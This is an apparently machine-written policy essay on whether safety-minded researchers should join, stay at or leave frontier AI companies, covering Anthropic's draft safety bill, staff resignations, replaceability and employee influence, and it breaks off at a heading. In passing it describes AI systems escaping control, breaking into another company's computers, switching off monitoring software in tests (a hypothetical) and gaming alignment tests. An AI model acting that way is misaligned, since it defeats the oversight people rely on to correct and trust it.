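The history of the pledge gives mixed support to this strategy of a race to the top, which works only while companies respond to one another's caution with their own. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did copy Anthropic, publishing similar safety frameworks within about eight months of its own. But in 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic later made its own restraint depend on competitors too.

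In the same week that it dropped the pledge, Anthropic took a great commercial risk by refusing the Pentagon's terms. It was evidently willing to lose a customer over how its models would be used, but it would not promise to fall behind in building them. The refusal therefore doesn't rebut the critics' argument, which is about the speed of development.

No public evidence shows that employees pushed for the change or tried to stop it. Mrinank Sharma had resigned earlier that month, but his letter was too vague to connect to the pledge.

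### What was in Anthropic's draft bill?

On 16 October 2026 *Politico* revealed that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress a draft federal law on AI safety. The company had already spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

The draft would have made the largest developers test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that companies could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

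Critics objected mainly to the conditions for stopping a model. As well as going through the Commerce Secretary and a single court for a 45-day order, the government would have to show:

- a foreseeable and imminent risk that the model would kill or badly hurt over 50 people, or do damage costing upwards of $1 billion;
- that the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control;
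- that nothing less restrictive would prevent the harm.

The judge would owe no deference to the department's view, and would have to weigh the harm an order might do to the developer.

The break-in at Hugging Face would not have met the threshold, because nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. Wiblin raises the more worrying case of a model with a credible 10% chance of causing human extinction in the following year. With about 8 billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 800 million lives, but it's unclear whether a judge would consider the danger "present or impending", which the draft required.

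The draft would also have stopped states from requiring safety plans, outside evaluations or incident reports, which would have undone most of the recent laws in California, Illinois and New York. Another clause listed the power to halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk as one that states would lose. But the clause was not connected to the part that overrode state law, apparently because of a drafting mistake, so states would technically have kept that power.

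### Did the bill undercut the case for a seat at the table?

According to thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Calvin thought the draft would leave people less protected from catastrophe than existing law. In June, Anthropic had said that Congress should leave state laws alone unless it passed something at least as strong as the company's own proposals. Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety bill, argued that the draft was weaker than those proposals. In 2025 Anthropic had even lobbied against a federal bill that would have blocked state AI laws, according to Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*.

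Hashim (2026) raises the objection most relevant to legitimation in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Anthropic had long justified building frontier models partly by saying that a leading company has influence in Washington and can use it to argue for adequate rules. Hashim thinks the company used that influence to ask for something much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before the House. Many safety-minded people had joined Anthropic to support the strategy, so this would be a serious drawback of their participation if Hashim is right.

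Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more favourable, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and saying no other frontier company had gone so far. He agreed that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways, but preferred some of the draft's terms for auditors, including better access to information. He was less impressed that auditors would not need a government licence, because they might then compete to offer companies the least troublesome audit.

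Bullock also saw a reason besides profit to limit the government's power. A president who disliked one AI company could use a broad power to shut down its models. Anthropic had realistic grounds to fear this, because the government had banned it from Pentagon work and forced it to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks in June. Wiblin accepts this but thinks it is a reason to leave the power with the states, or at least to let state attorneys general go to the same court. His suggestion would protect Anthropic from a hostile president without relying on one official to stop a dangerous model, so fear of the president alone doesn't easily explain why the draft restricts the states.

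### Anthropic's defence and its revisions

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs, replied on 18 October. thezvi quotes his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and disputes it point by point. Cimino said congressional offices had wanted to see the June proposals as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic hoped would pass. He said the company had taken the threshold for harm from California law. He also said that, in response to the summer's break-ins, the draft let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally as well as from releasing it. thezvi agrees this last change was a big improvement, but thinks a government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards.

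Cimino promised to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. Anthropic would also reconsider the threshold and look for ways to stop companies choosing the most lenient evaluator. Sacks, by contrast, complained that the bill would reach too far into Silicon Valley and harm startups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

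Amodei went much further on 30 November. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he now wanted federal law to set a minimum, with states free to be stricter. His proposal would let the government block the training or use of a model if its capabilities passed set limits without matching progress on safeguards. Companies would remain liable for harm even if they had followed the new rules.

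This met one of the critics' main objections, but Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the six weeks since the leak. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that on 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, said she would rewrite it so that stronger state laws survived. By the time Amodei accepted a federal minimum, a law that overrode stricter state rules had little chance of passing.

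Outside critics seem to deserve the most credit for the October concessions. Cimino announced the concessions two days after the leak and directed them at the critics' objections. Staff may have complained too. thezvi had hurried to publish partly so that employees could ask questions, and Wiblin urged them to speak up. But no public account describes a petition, a meeting or a threat to resign over the bill, and Cimino didn't mention any.

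The episode also suggests that employing many people who worry about AI did little to restrain what Anthropic asked of Congress. Wiblin complains that the company made it hard for insiders to object because it worked privately, and some of them may have learned of the bill from *Politico*. Policy staff could prevent this in future by showing colleagues the company's draft laws before sending them to Congress. This draft leaked anyway, though staff might still worry that sharing drafts would lead to leaks.

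One critic had earlier claimed that Anthropic behaved better than its competitors in lobbying over SB 1047 only because of pressure from its staff. A defender of the company called this false, and neither produced evidence that an outsider could check.

### Did executives absorb the protest?

When Amodei and other executives signed the July letter about pacing AI development, they might have been responding to their staff, or they might have been adopting the protest's language while carrying on as before. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), a study of 53 American protest groups, the sociologist William Gamson asked separately whether a group's opponents accepted it as a legitimate voice and whether it gained anything it wanted. He used the term co-optation for cases where opponents accepted a group but gave it nothing.

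In mid-October, the companies' response to the letter looked a good deal like co-optation. OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it on the first day, but over the next three months its signatories had much less to show on its main subject. Both companies kept training more powerful models, and Anthropic's draft bill contained nothing on controlling the pace of development. Cimino explained that the ideas in Amodei's September essay were so new that Anthropic hadn't yet worked out whether they could become law.

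The evidence had changed by the end of November. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. InfoCom reports that dozens of technical employees had moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others would follow. Anthropic also planned to wait 14 days after finishing a powerful model before using it to help develop the next one.

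These are real but modest sacrifices for a company that had just sold shares to the public. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as Anthropic plans to try on its own. He would presumably say that a company that waits alone falls behind its competitors, while a law would make them wait too.

We still can't credit the staff with the delay. Amodei and four other co-founders had signed the letter, so he may have been leading his employees as much as following them. He ruled out a security incident as the cause, but he didn't say who proposed the delay. We would have good evidence of staff influence if a dated memo showed that researchers asked for the delay before the executives had planned it.

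### Do insiders reassure the public?

No published poll or experiment seems to have tested whether people trust an AI company more because safety researchers work there, or how a warning from an employee changes that trust. The November exit poll on AI and data centres didn't separate employees' warnings from other influences, such as electricity bills. Confident claims that insiders calm or alarm the public are therefore guesses.

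*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), by Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz, reports experiments with American voters, environmental activists and government officials. All three groups became less inclined to seek stricter regulation when companies adopted modest voluntary programmes to protect the environment. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. This supports the claim that reassurance lowers the pressure for outside control. It is also a reason to watch how legislators respond to the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed with Trump. But the experiments tested company programmes, and people may react differently to learning who works at a company.

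Warnings from insiders might undermine the legitimacy of unchecked commercial development. In an experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) found that people believed a speaker more when he argued against his own interests. Even a convicted criminal was persuasive when he called for tougher courts. An AI employee who asks for regulation that could reduce the value of her shares may be more persuasive for the same reason, unless her audience suspects that she is advertising how powerful the product is.

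Members of Congress did not seem reassured in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned and Amodei published his essay. Representative Ro Khanna said that Amodei's plan "doesn't go nearly far enough", and asked for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties. Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI's newest model withdrawn from public use if the company could not guarantee its safety. Representative Ted Lieu thanked Amodei for his leadership, then asked whether Anthropic could certify that it could turn its models off, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Critics of participation worry about this kind of goodwill, but Lieu still asked for more.

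Some of the industry's supporters also think that warnings from insiders increase the demand for regulation. The investor Gavin Baker complained in August that Amodei had helped cause a public backlash, particularly against data centres. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026), Amodei replied that people distrusted companies and governments in general, and that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised. Baker has a reason to blame the warnings, because he wants Amodei to be more positive about the industry, and Amodei has a reason to deny that they did any damage.

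Ellen and Baker could both be right, because they are describing different behaviour. If a well-known researcher works at an AI company and says nothing in public, outsiders can assume she is satisfied, but they can't if she says her employer is moving too fast. The legitimation argument is therefore strongest against employees who stay silent, including those who do so because of their contracts or shares, and weakest against those who openly criticise their employer.

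A polling company could test this quite cheaply. It would describe the same AI company to three randomly chosen groups, mentioning its safety team to the first, omitting the team for the second, and adding a named employee's warning for the third. It would then ask each group how strictly the government should regulate the company. If the first group wanted less regulation than the second, critics would have their first direct evidence of legitimation, and the third group's answers would show whether speaking out can reverse the effect.

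## Is it better to stay, leave or never join?

An employee who fears that her silence makes an AI company look respectable can speak up or leave. Albert Hirschman thought that each choice affects how well the other works. If the members who care most about an organisation can easily go elsewhere, they tend to leave first, and the organisation loses the people who would have complained loudest. But managers may listen more to an employee who could leave, because they want to keep her.

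Hirschman got the idea from the Nigerian railways, which performed badly despite competition from trucks. According to The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*, firms with cargo to ship had quickly switched to trucks. The government subsidised the railways, so their managers didn't much mind the lost revenue, and the customers who might have forced them to improve had left.

OpenAI may have had a similar problem. The seven employees who left and founded Anthropic in 2021 and the safety researchers who left in 2024 were among the people most likely to object to what OpenAI did next. The founding of Anthropic added another company to the AI race, but it also put some outside pressure on OpenAI, which then had to compete with Anthropic for researchers and later copied its safety policy.

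A firm that switched from rail to trucks no longer suffered from late trains, but a researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic is still in danger if the race between them ends badly. Hirschman recognised a similar problem in education, where parents who move their children to private schools may leave the public schools worse and then have to live in a less educated society.

It is also hard to use a rival's job offer to demand slower development. The company may want to keep a researcher who threatens to join a competitor, but her threat also gives managers a reason to worry about the competitor's progress. A threat to leave frontier work altogether would be more consistent with her complaint, but managers may not believe she would give up so much.

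A political scientist who revisited Hirschman's book around its fiftieth anniversary argued that leaders respond best when members can leave easily or can't leave at all. Members who can't leave have a strong reason to organise. Leaders respond less well when leaving is possible but difficult. Many AI employees with unvested shares seem to be in this position. They can leave, but they may prefer to wait quietly for another year.

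Some research on customers suggests that people complain more when they have few alternatives. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) studied tweets to major American airlines and found that customers were more likely to complain in markets that a few companies dominated. There are few frontier AI companies too, but employees risk more by complaining than passengers do, so the result may not carry over to them.

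### The case for joining

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours summarises its advice as "it's complicated". Its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024) recommends considering jobs that directly reduce the risk of catastrophe. These include researching how to make models safe, protecting them from theft, and writing the rules for releasing them. Someone doing this work inside a company has better models, more computing power and more knowledgeable colleagues than she would elsewhere, and may learn a great deal that helps her later in her career.

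The guidance advises against most other jobs at these companies, including marketing, human resources and research that makes models more capable, unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders enough to want it to succeed. Although it is one of the best-known sources of advice in favour of some AI company jobs, it treats influence over a company's culture or decisions as a bonus that probably shouldn't be a major reason for joining.

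According to a part of the guidance that is now out of date, work on a model after its initial training is less likely to speed up the development of the most powerful AI. Since then, companies have used further training after that stage to produce reasoning models, which are much better at mathematics and programming. A recruit who relied on this advice in 2026 could easily underestimate how much her work accelerates AI.

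80,000 Hours also discloses that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of its largest funder, is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. But 80,000 Hours warns readers away from the large majority of jobs at these companies, so its guidance hardly promotes working there.

Joe Carlsmith worked for the same funder, then called Open Philanthropy, before he moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He acknowledged a serious objection to his own job, which is that better instructions would do little good if the worst danger comes from AI models that disobey them.

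Carlsmith thought that Anthropic probably did more good than harm, though he was less sure than he wanted to be. A frontier company can study dangerous behaviour in the newest models, publish what it finds and support regulation with unusual authority. The AI industry looked worse to him when he imagined it without Anthropic. He added that a fair comparison would have to consider what all of Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, which is very hard to know.

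His decision didn't depend on the answer, because he thought a person could do good inside an organisation that did harm overall. He joined even though he put the chance that this technology would destroy humanity's future at 10% or more, and thought a wiser world would not let any company build superintelligence yet. But he didn't think Anthropic should shut down alone, since some competitors intended to carry on regardless.

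Before he started, Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic on terms for speaking publicly. He needs the company's approval to publish writing about his own work there, but can otherwise write freely about AI as long as he makes clear that he isn't speaking for Anthropic. He said that if he couldn't write as he wanted, he would have a strong reason to leave. Most recruits don't have an established public reputation to bargain with, but they could still ask for the same terms.

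He was also wary of any plan that relied on Anthropic making crippling commercial sacrifices. His caution looked wise within four months of his arrival, when the company dropped its promise to pause.

### The case against joining

When software engineers ask Joe Rogero whether they should work at a frontier AI company, he always says no. He thinks these companies mainly produce research that makes AI more capable, and that none of them is on track to make superhuman AI safe. In his view, their safety research mostly helps them keep building AI, either by improving the product or by giving them an excuse to continue.

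Rogero and 80,000 Hours both discuss reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. It made chatbots easier to control and much easier to sell. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of such research still reduces the danger overall. Rogero admires some of the companies' findings and would like to see more, but he thinks the companies are developing AI too fast for the research to keep up. Nobody has measured whether the research does more to reduce the danger or to increase it.

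He also doubts that a job at one of these companies is a good way to learn, because they offer limited mentoring and anyone skilled enough to get hired could probably do good research elsewhere. He is most dismissive of the hope of steering a company from inside, which he thinks safety-minded people have already tried and failed to do. In his view, a newcomer would have to gain influence, avoid absorbing the company's outlook, and then push against its financial interests for long enough to make a difference.

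Rogero has more sympathy for people who stay so that they can raise the alarm in an emergency, but he has three doubts about their plan:

- Seniority limits access. Companies worried about leaks will keep the most important information to a few senior people, some of whom already say privately that they would speak out.
- The warning works once. Even if the law prevents a company from firing someone who has spoken out, managers can keep that person away from sensitive work. An employee may therefore save her warning for a better moment until it is too late.
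- The evidence must be clear. There may never be one obvious turning point, and a test result that terrifies a researcher may mean nothing to a politician.

The events of 2026 support some of this. OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had pressed for more outside oversight. Whatever the company's real reason, they could no longer warn anyone about its newest models from direct knowledge. The employees who described unsafe models to Axios in November offered no test results that outsiders could check.

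But Rogero was probably too pessimistic about employees' access to leaders and about their having only one chance to speak out. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak were not executives, but they could put proposals to OpenAI's leaders, and Korbak became the main technical contact for an investigation into the company's worst accident. Evan Hubinger kept his job at Anthropic after saying publicly that AI could kill everyone, so employees may be able to repeat general warnings, even if they can disclose a secret only once.

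### Would they have more influence in government?

Rogero thinks the most urgent and neglected work is in policy and the technical work it needs, such as finding ways to check whether companies obey a rule. Several of the places he and 80,000 Hours recommend are government bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute.

The argument for government work had become stronger by December 2026 because a new Congress was about to consider several AI bills. An adviser who understood how companies train models could explain why a draft bill's 45-day limit on stopping a dangerous model might be too short. The same person might not have known about the bill if they had been working at Anthropic.

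Government bodies also can't pay as much as AI companies, so their jobs are harder to fill, and a capable person who takes one is less likely to displace someone equally good. However, a former AI company employee may find such a job harder to get. 80,000 Hours notes that employers who value independence may worry about her history, especially if she still owns shares in the company.

An official's influence depends on politicians, though, and in September the US president rejected new guardrails. Government testers may also see only the models and records that a company agrees to show them. Working in government is probably the better way to shape future laws, but anyone trying to stop an upcoming release still needs colleagues inside the company.

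### A worked example

Part of the disagreement about joining concerns replaceability, which is the share of a person's work that someone else would have done had they not taken the job. It reduces both the good and the harm that a person can claim. We can write the effect of taking a job as:

Net effect = safety benefit not otherwise supplied − acceleration not otherwise supplied − legitimation cost

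Suppose Halden, the imaginary AI company, offers a job to a safety researcher called Lena. The numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary. Her work has a 2% chance of preventing 100 units of harm, so it prevents 2 units in expectation. Someone else would have done half of that work if she hadn't joined, so her joining prevents 1 unit in expectation.

The same work makes Halden's models more useful and speeds up the race, which does 5 units of harm. If someone else would have done 90% of that harm anyway, Lena is responsible for 0.5 units. Her good reputation also makes Halden look more trustworthy than it is, which we estimate does another 0.3 units of harm.

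| | Others would supply 90% of the acceleration | Others would supply 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Safety benefit not otherwise supplied | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Acceleration not otherwise supplied | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Legitimation cost | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Net effect | +0.2 | −0.8 |

Lena does slightly more good than harm if her replaceability is 90%, but clearly more harm than good if it is 70%. The two effects balance at 86%, and nobody could estimate replaceability accurately enough to tell 86% from 90%. The result is just as sensitive to the safety estimate. If her chance of preventing the harm were 1% instead of 2%, the net effect would be −0.3 even with the more favourable figure for acceleration.

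80,000 Hours thinks that replaceability is "usually too hard to model" to be an important consideration. It adds that a company normally makes an offer because it expects the candidate to do the job better than the next person, and that high salaries suggest the companies can't find enough good people. Both points imply that recruits are less replaceable than they may like to think. An anonymous expert it consulted argued that one more researcher would hardly matter, because around 6,000 authors attended a leading machine-learning conference in 2021. But most of those authors weren't training frontier models, and joining a small team that does could have a much larger effect.

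The calculation also ignores what happens to the candidate whom Lena beats. If he takes a job at another frontier company, he will speed up AI there instead, and the industry will have one more capable researcher than if she had stayed out. In that case, even if Halden could have replaced 90% of her work by hiring him, the industry as a whole may have been able to replace much less of it.

Even if the total were positive, Lena might do more good elsewhere. If a government job were worth 0.6 on the same scale, taking Halden's job at 0.2 would be a mistake. The sum also leaves out her leverage as an employee, such as the chance to refuse a dangerous assignment or join a petition, and the possibility that the job would change her judgement. It doesn't include the effect of hundreds of candidates making the same choice together.

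Some people would object to the method itself. 80,000 Hours says there is a strong common-sense moral case against doing a job you believe is harmful, even if someone else would do it instead. On this view, people are responsible for their own actions, so Lena can't excuse building something dangerous by saying the next applicant would have built it.

### What did earlier departures achieve?

Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* distinguishes two reasons for leaving a group. People may want to stop being complicit in what the group does, or they may hope that their departure will signal a problem and make the group change. Resigning always ends their complicity, so the question is how often it also makes the group change.

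Jan Leike's resignation in May 2024 drew public attention to the Superalignment team's shortage of computing power, but OpenAI closed the team instead of giving it more. Within two weeks, Leike had joined Anthropic to continue similar research. The move probably helped his research, but OpenAI lost one of the few critics senior enough to argue with its executives.

Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as AI became more powerful. His refusal to sign its exit agreement helped end a practice that had silenced others, the clearest concession that any of these departures produced. He then founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, which in 2025 published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how automated AI research could end in disaster. Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. Few insiders could expect him to read their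 memos, but no federal law followed the story's publication.

Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February 2026 seems to have changed nothing at the company. His letter made no specific request, and he hoped to study poetry. He may simply have wanted to stop, and if so, calling his resignation a failure would be unfair.

These are all resignations that journalists noticed. A company may have improved something after a researcher left quietly and told her manager why, and many other researchers may have left without any effect. The public cases do suggest that it helps to have a specific complaint and something useful to do afterwards.

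### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic doing research to improve pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Even 80,000 Hours' fairly permissive guidance would put this among the jobs to be most careful about. He first decided only to leave, because he felt he couldn't be part of it any more, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

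When he resigned in September 2026, he posted his reasons online. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private. He thought that many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

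Coxon said in later interviews that he didn't think existing models could cause human extinction. He feared a system that improved itself faster than people could supervise it, and told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He wanted AI companies to coordinate, and suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary.

Jacob Coxon expected that the pressure to race would make Anthropic cut corners, but he did not accuse it of a particular wrong. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had worked there for only four months and had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors. His warning was therefore mostly a prediction. It also described what his colleagues believed, which was the only part outsiders could check.

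Coxon's colleagues confirmed much of what he said. Three Anthropic researchers, including Coxon, spoke out that night, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right about what staff believed and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. He added that the company was trying its best and that the risk from current models was low.

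NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* reports that Coxon left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, but still held OpenAI stock. If anything, that stock gave him a reason to keep quiet about OpenAI, which he had also criticised.

The posts drew more than 125 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that people had given versions of the same warning for years. The break-in at Hugging Face two months earlier had made it easier to imagine AI out of control. The speaker's former colleagues also agreed with him, so this time nobody could dismiss him as out of touch with them.

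Mint notes that Anthropic claimed to be putting safety ahead of speed where the two conflicted. Dario Amodei's essay on pacing followed within days of the resignation. Coxon may have influenced its timing, but Amodei had already signed the July letter, and such a long essay about the company's strategy probably took him more than a few days to write.

Coxon won far more attention than anyone who had resigned before him, but only a small part of what he asked for. The calls for action in Congress led to no new law. Fortune (2026) reported that the United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked countries that week for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety, though he may not have been responding to Coxon. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed one training run, but neither company had stopped improving its models and no ban seemed likely soon.

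Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, although they agreed about the danger. Both may have chosen well, because they did different work. Coxon was helping to make models more capable, so by leaving he stopped contributing his skills to the race he objected to. Hubinger was trying to make models safe, and his public agreement counted for more because he still worked at Anthropic. If he had resigned the same night, the company would have lost an alignment leader willing to contradict its reassurances.

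### Joseph Rotblat and the atomic bomb

The physicist Joseph Rotblat, a Pole working in Britain, joined the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos in 1944 because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up. He decided that he no longer had a reason to be there, and left in December, before the project had succeeded.

Rotblat recalled in his 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project" that security officers had wrongly suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He also had to agree not to discuss his real reasons for leaving with his colleagues. They therefore did not learn why he had left, and the project carried on without him. He thought that some of them stayed out of scientific curiosity and planned to wait until after the first test to worry about how the bomb would be used. Others, he thought, feared for their careers or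 believed that the bomb would save American lives.

Rotblat turned to medical physics and campaigned against nuclear weapons. In 1957 he helped to start the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could talk privately about disarmament. He ran the organisation for its first 16 years, and historians often credit its meetings with contributing to the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

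His career shows that someone can leave a dangerous project and still influence the technology, but that this can take many years. The first Pugwash meeting came more than 12 years after he left Los Alamos, and the test ban six years after that. Coxon said his colleagues at Anthropic regarded the next year or two as "crunch time". If they are right, an AI researcher who resigns now can't count on having nearly two decades to influence the technology from outside.

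A scientist could also stay on the bomb project and still join the disarmament movement. Leo Szilard stayed until the end of the war, organised the petition against using the bomb on Japan without warning, and also attended the first Pugwash meeting. Neither Szilard's petition nor Rotblat's departure prevented the bombing of Hiroshima, and both men had more influence later, when they could speak openly and work with scientists from other countries.

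Rotblat had joined to keep up with a particular rival, so when that rival dropped out he could see that his reason no longer applied. Employees at AI companies lack such a clear signal. Anthropic's staff also justify their work by pointing to competitors, but they have several, and another can always enter the race. Coxon thought people exaggerated the threat from OpenAI and China to justify moving faster. An employee who stays because of that threat could write down now what evidence would convince her that it had passed, and ask a friend outside the company to hold her to it.

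## Should employees have this much say over public policy?

People who argue for staying and people who argue for leaving both assume that it would be good if worried employees got more of what they want, but others object to that. Nobody elected these employees, they earn far more than most people, and many own shares whose value depends on the rules they ask for. Even if they are right about the dangers of AI, they may have no better claim than anyone else to decide how a country responds.

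In October 2026, policymakers in Washington had a more practical complaint. Curi reported that AI companies had frustrated them by opposing regulation at some points and supporting it at others. A source close to the Trump administration told her that OpenAI no longer led on policy and that its researchers had "neutered" the company. But a White House official called OpenAI an incredible partner and pointed to the accord it had just signed with the president.

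The source may not have been an official, and the administration disliked many of the rules that researchers wanted. Someone who supported those rules might have praised OpenAI for listening to its experts. Still, a legislator who compromises with a company's lobbyists needs to know that the company will stand by the agreement. But a company has good reason to change its mind about regulation when its agents have just broken into another company's computers.

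### Persuading a government or overruling it

The democratic objection applies to some kinds of influence more than others. The employees who signed the July letter left the decision with elected officials, who could ignore them. Researchers who persuade their company to lobby for a different law may do so privately, but Congress still decides. A few scientists who threaten to resign unless their employer refuses a military contract have a power that most citizens lack, because they might deprive an elected government of something it wants. Even then, the government can often buy a similar model from a competitor.

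Defenders of employees' influence point out that companies already lobby. Anthropic could have shown Congress its draft bill whether or not any researcher had an opinion about it. If researchers stayed out of politics, then, executives and investors would gain influence and voters would not. This is a good reply to people who object only to employees' influence, but it is less convincing to those who think the whole industry has too much.

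Employees also have the same political rights as everyone else. An engineer can write to her senator, sign a letter or leave a job she dislikes. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so it doesn't stop a private company from firing her, but California law forbids employers to control their employees' politics by threatening dismissal. These rights don't give her opinion more weight than anyone else's.

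A better reason to listen to her is that otherwise only executives would speak for the people who know the systems, and the executives' account may be incomplete. METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It also read both the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

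In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A senator who relied on Anthropic's public report could have underestimated how quickly the company was moving, and its researchers were among the few people who could have corrected that impression.

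Employees may also use their power for ends other than safety, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 when they demanded Sam Altman's return. Someone who thinks their demand was a mistake can't defend employee power just by listing times when employees asked for more safety.

### What does inside knowledge qualify someone to say?

Suppose an engineer at Halden, the imaginary AI company, tells a Senate committee that the company's newest model switched off its monitoring software in 14 of 200 tests. She adds that the next model will probably be able to do this undetected and that Congress should ban further training for 18 months. If she ran the tests, the senators have good reason to believe her about the 14 failures, and they can ask for the logs. Her forecast is less certain because it depends on research that nobody has done yet. Whether a ban would work depends on courts, foreign competitors and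 what people would lose by waiting, and she may know no more about these than the senators do.

Even test results can be hard to interpret. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may score well on alignment tests only because its training taught it to game them. An insider may therefore know what happened in a test without knowing whether the model is dangerous. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, wants companies to make the evidence transparent so that safety standards don't have to rest on experts' private judgement.

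Employees can also find it hard to measure their own work. In interviews and informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as a year earlier.

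Both figures could be right because they measure different things. Suppose researchers spend 55% of a project's time on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and 45% waiting for experiments to run. The project then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 of its former time, or about half, so they finish about twice as many projects. But self-reports can also be badly wrong. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower.

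Some evidence suggests that insiders judge progress better than outsiders. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, who later joined METR, had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Six weeks before METR published its study, Anthropic had put the figure at 1.5 or more. Anthropic was closer, but the comparison is unfair to Greenblatt because he was forecasting, while Anthropic was describing something that had largely happened.

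AI experts have also done better than skilled outside forecasters on at least one well-known question. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of prediction, put the chance at 2.3%, and AI experts at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups had been too cautious, and the experts were not a sample of company staff.

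Experts can also be overconfident. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American hospitals were still short of radiologists. Hinton knew a lot about image recognition but probably less about the rest of a radiologist's job.

Technical knowledge also can't settle what people should want. Two researchers may agree that a new model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster but disagree about whether faster medical research is worth that risk. The people who signed the July letter saw similar technology at work and still disagreed about whether to slow down.

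AI experts may want much the same as the public on regulation. The Pew Research Center surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and about 1,000 AI experts in 2024. Among the experts, 56% thought AI would be good for the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But 56% of the experts and 58% of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Pew's experts included many academics, so the survey is only a rough guide to opinion inside the companies. If employees hold similar views, those who ask for stricter rules are asking for something most Americans also seem to want.

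### Works councils

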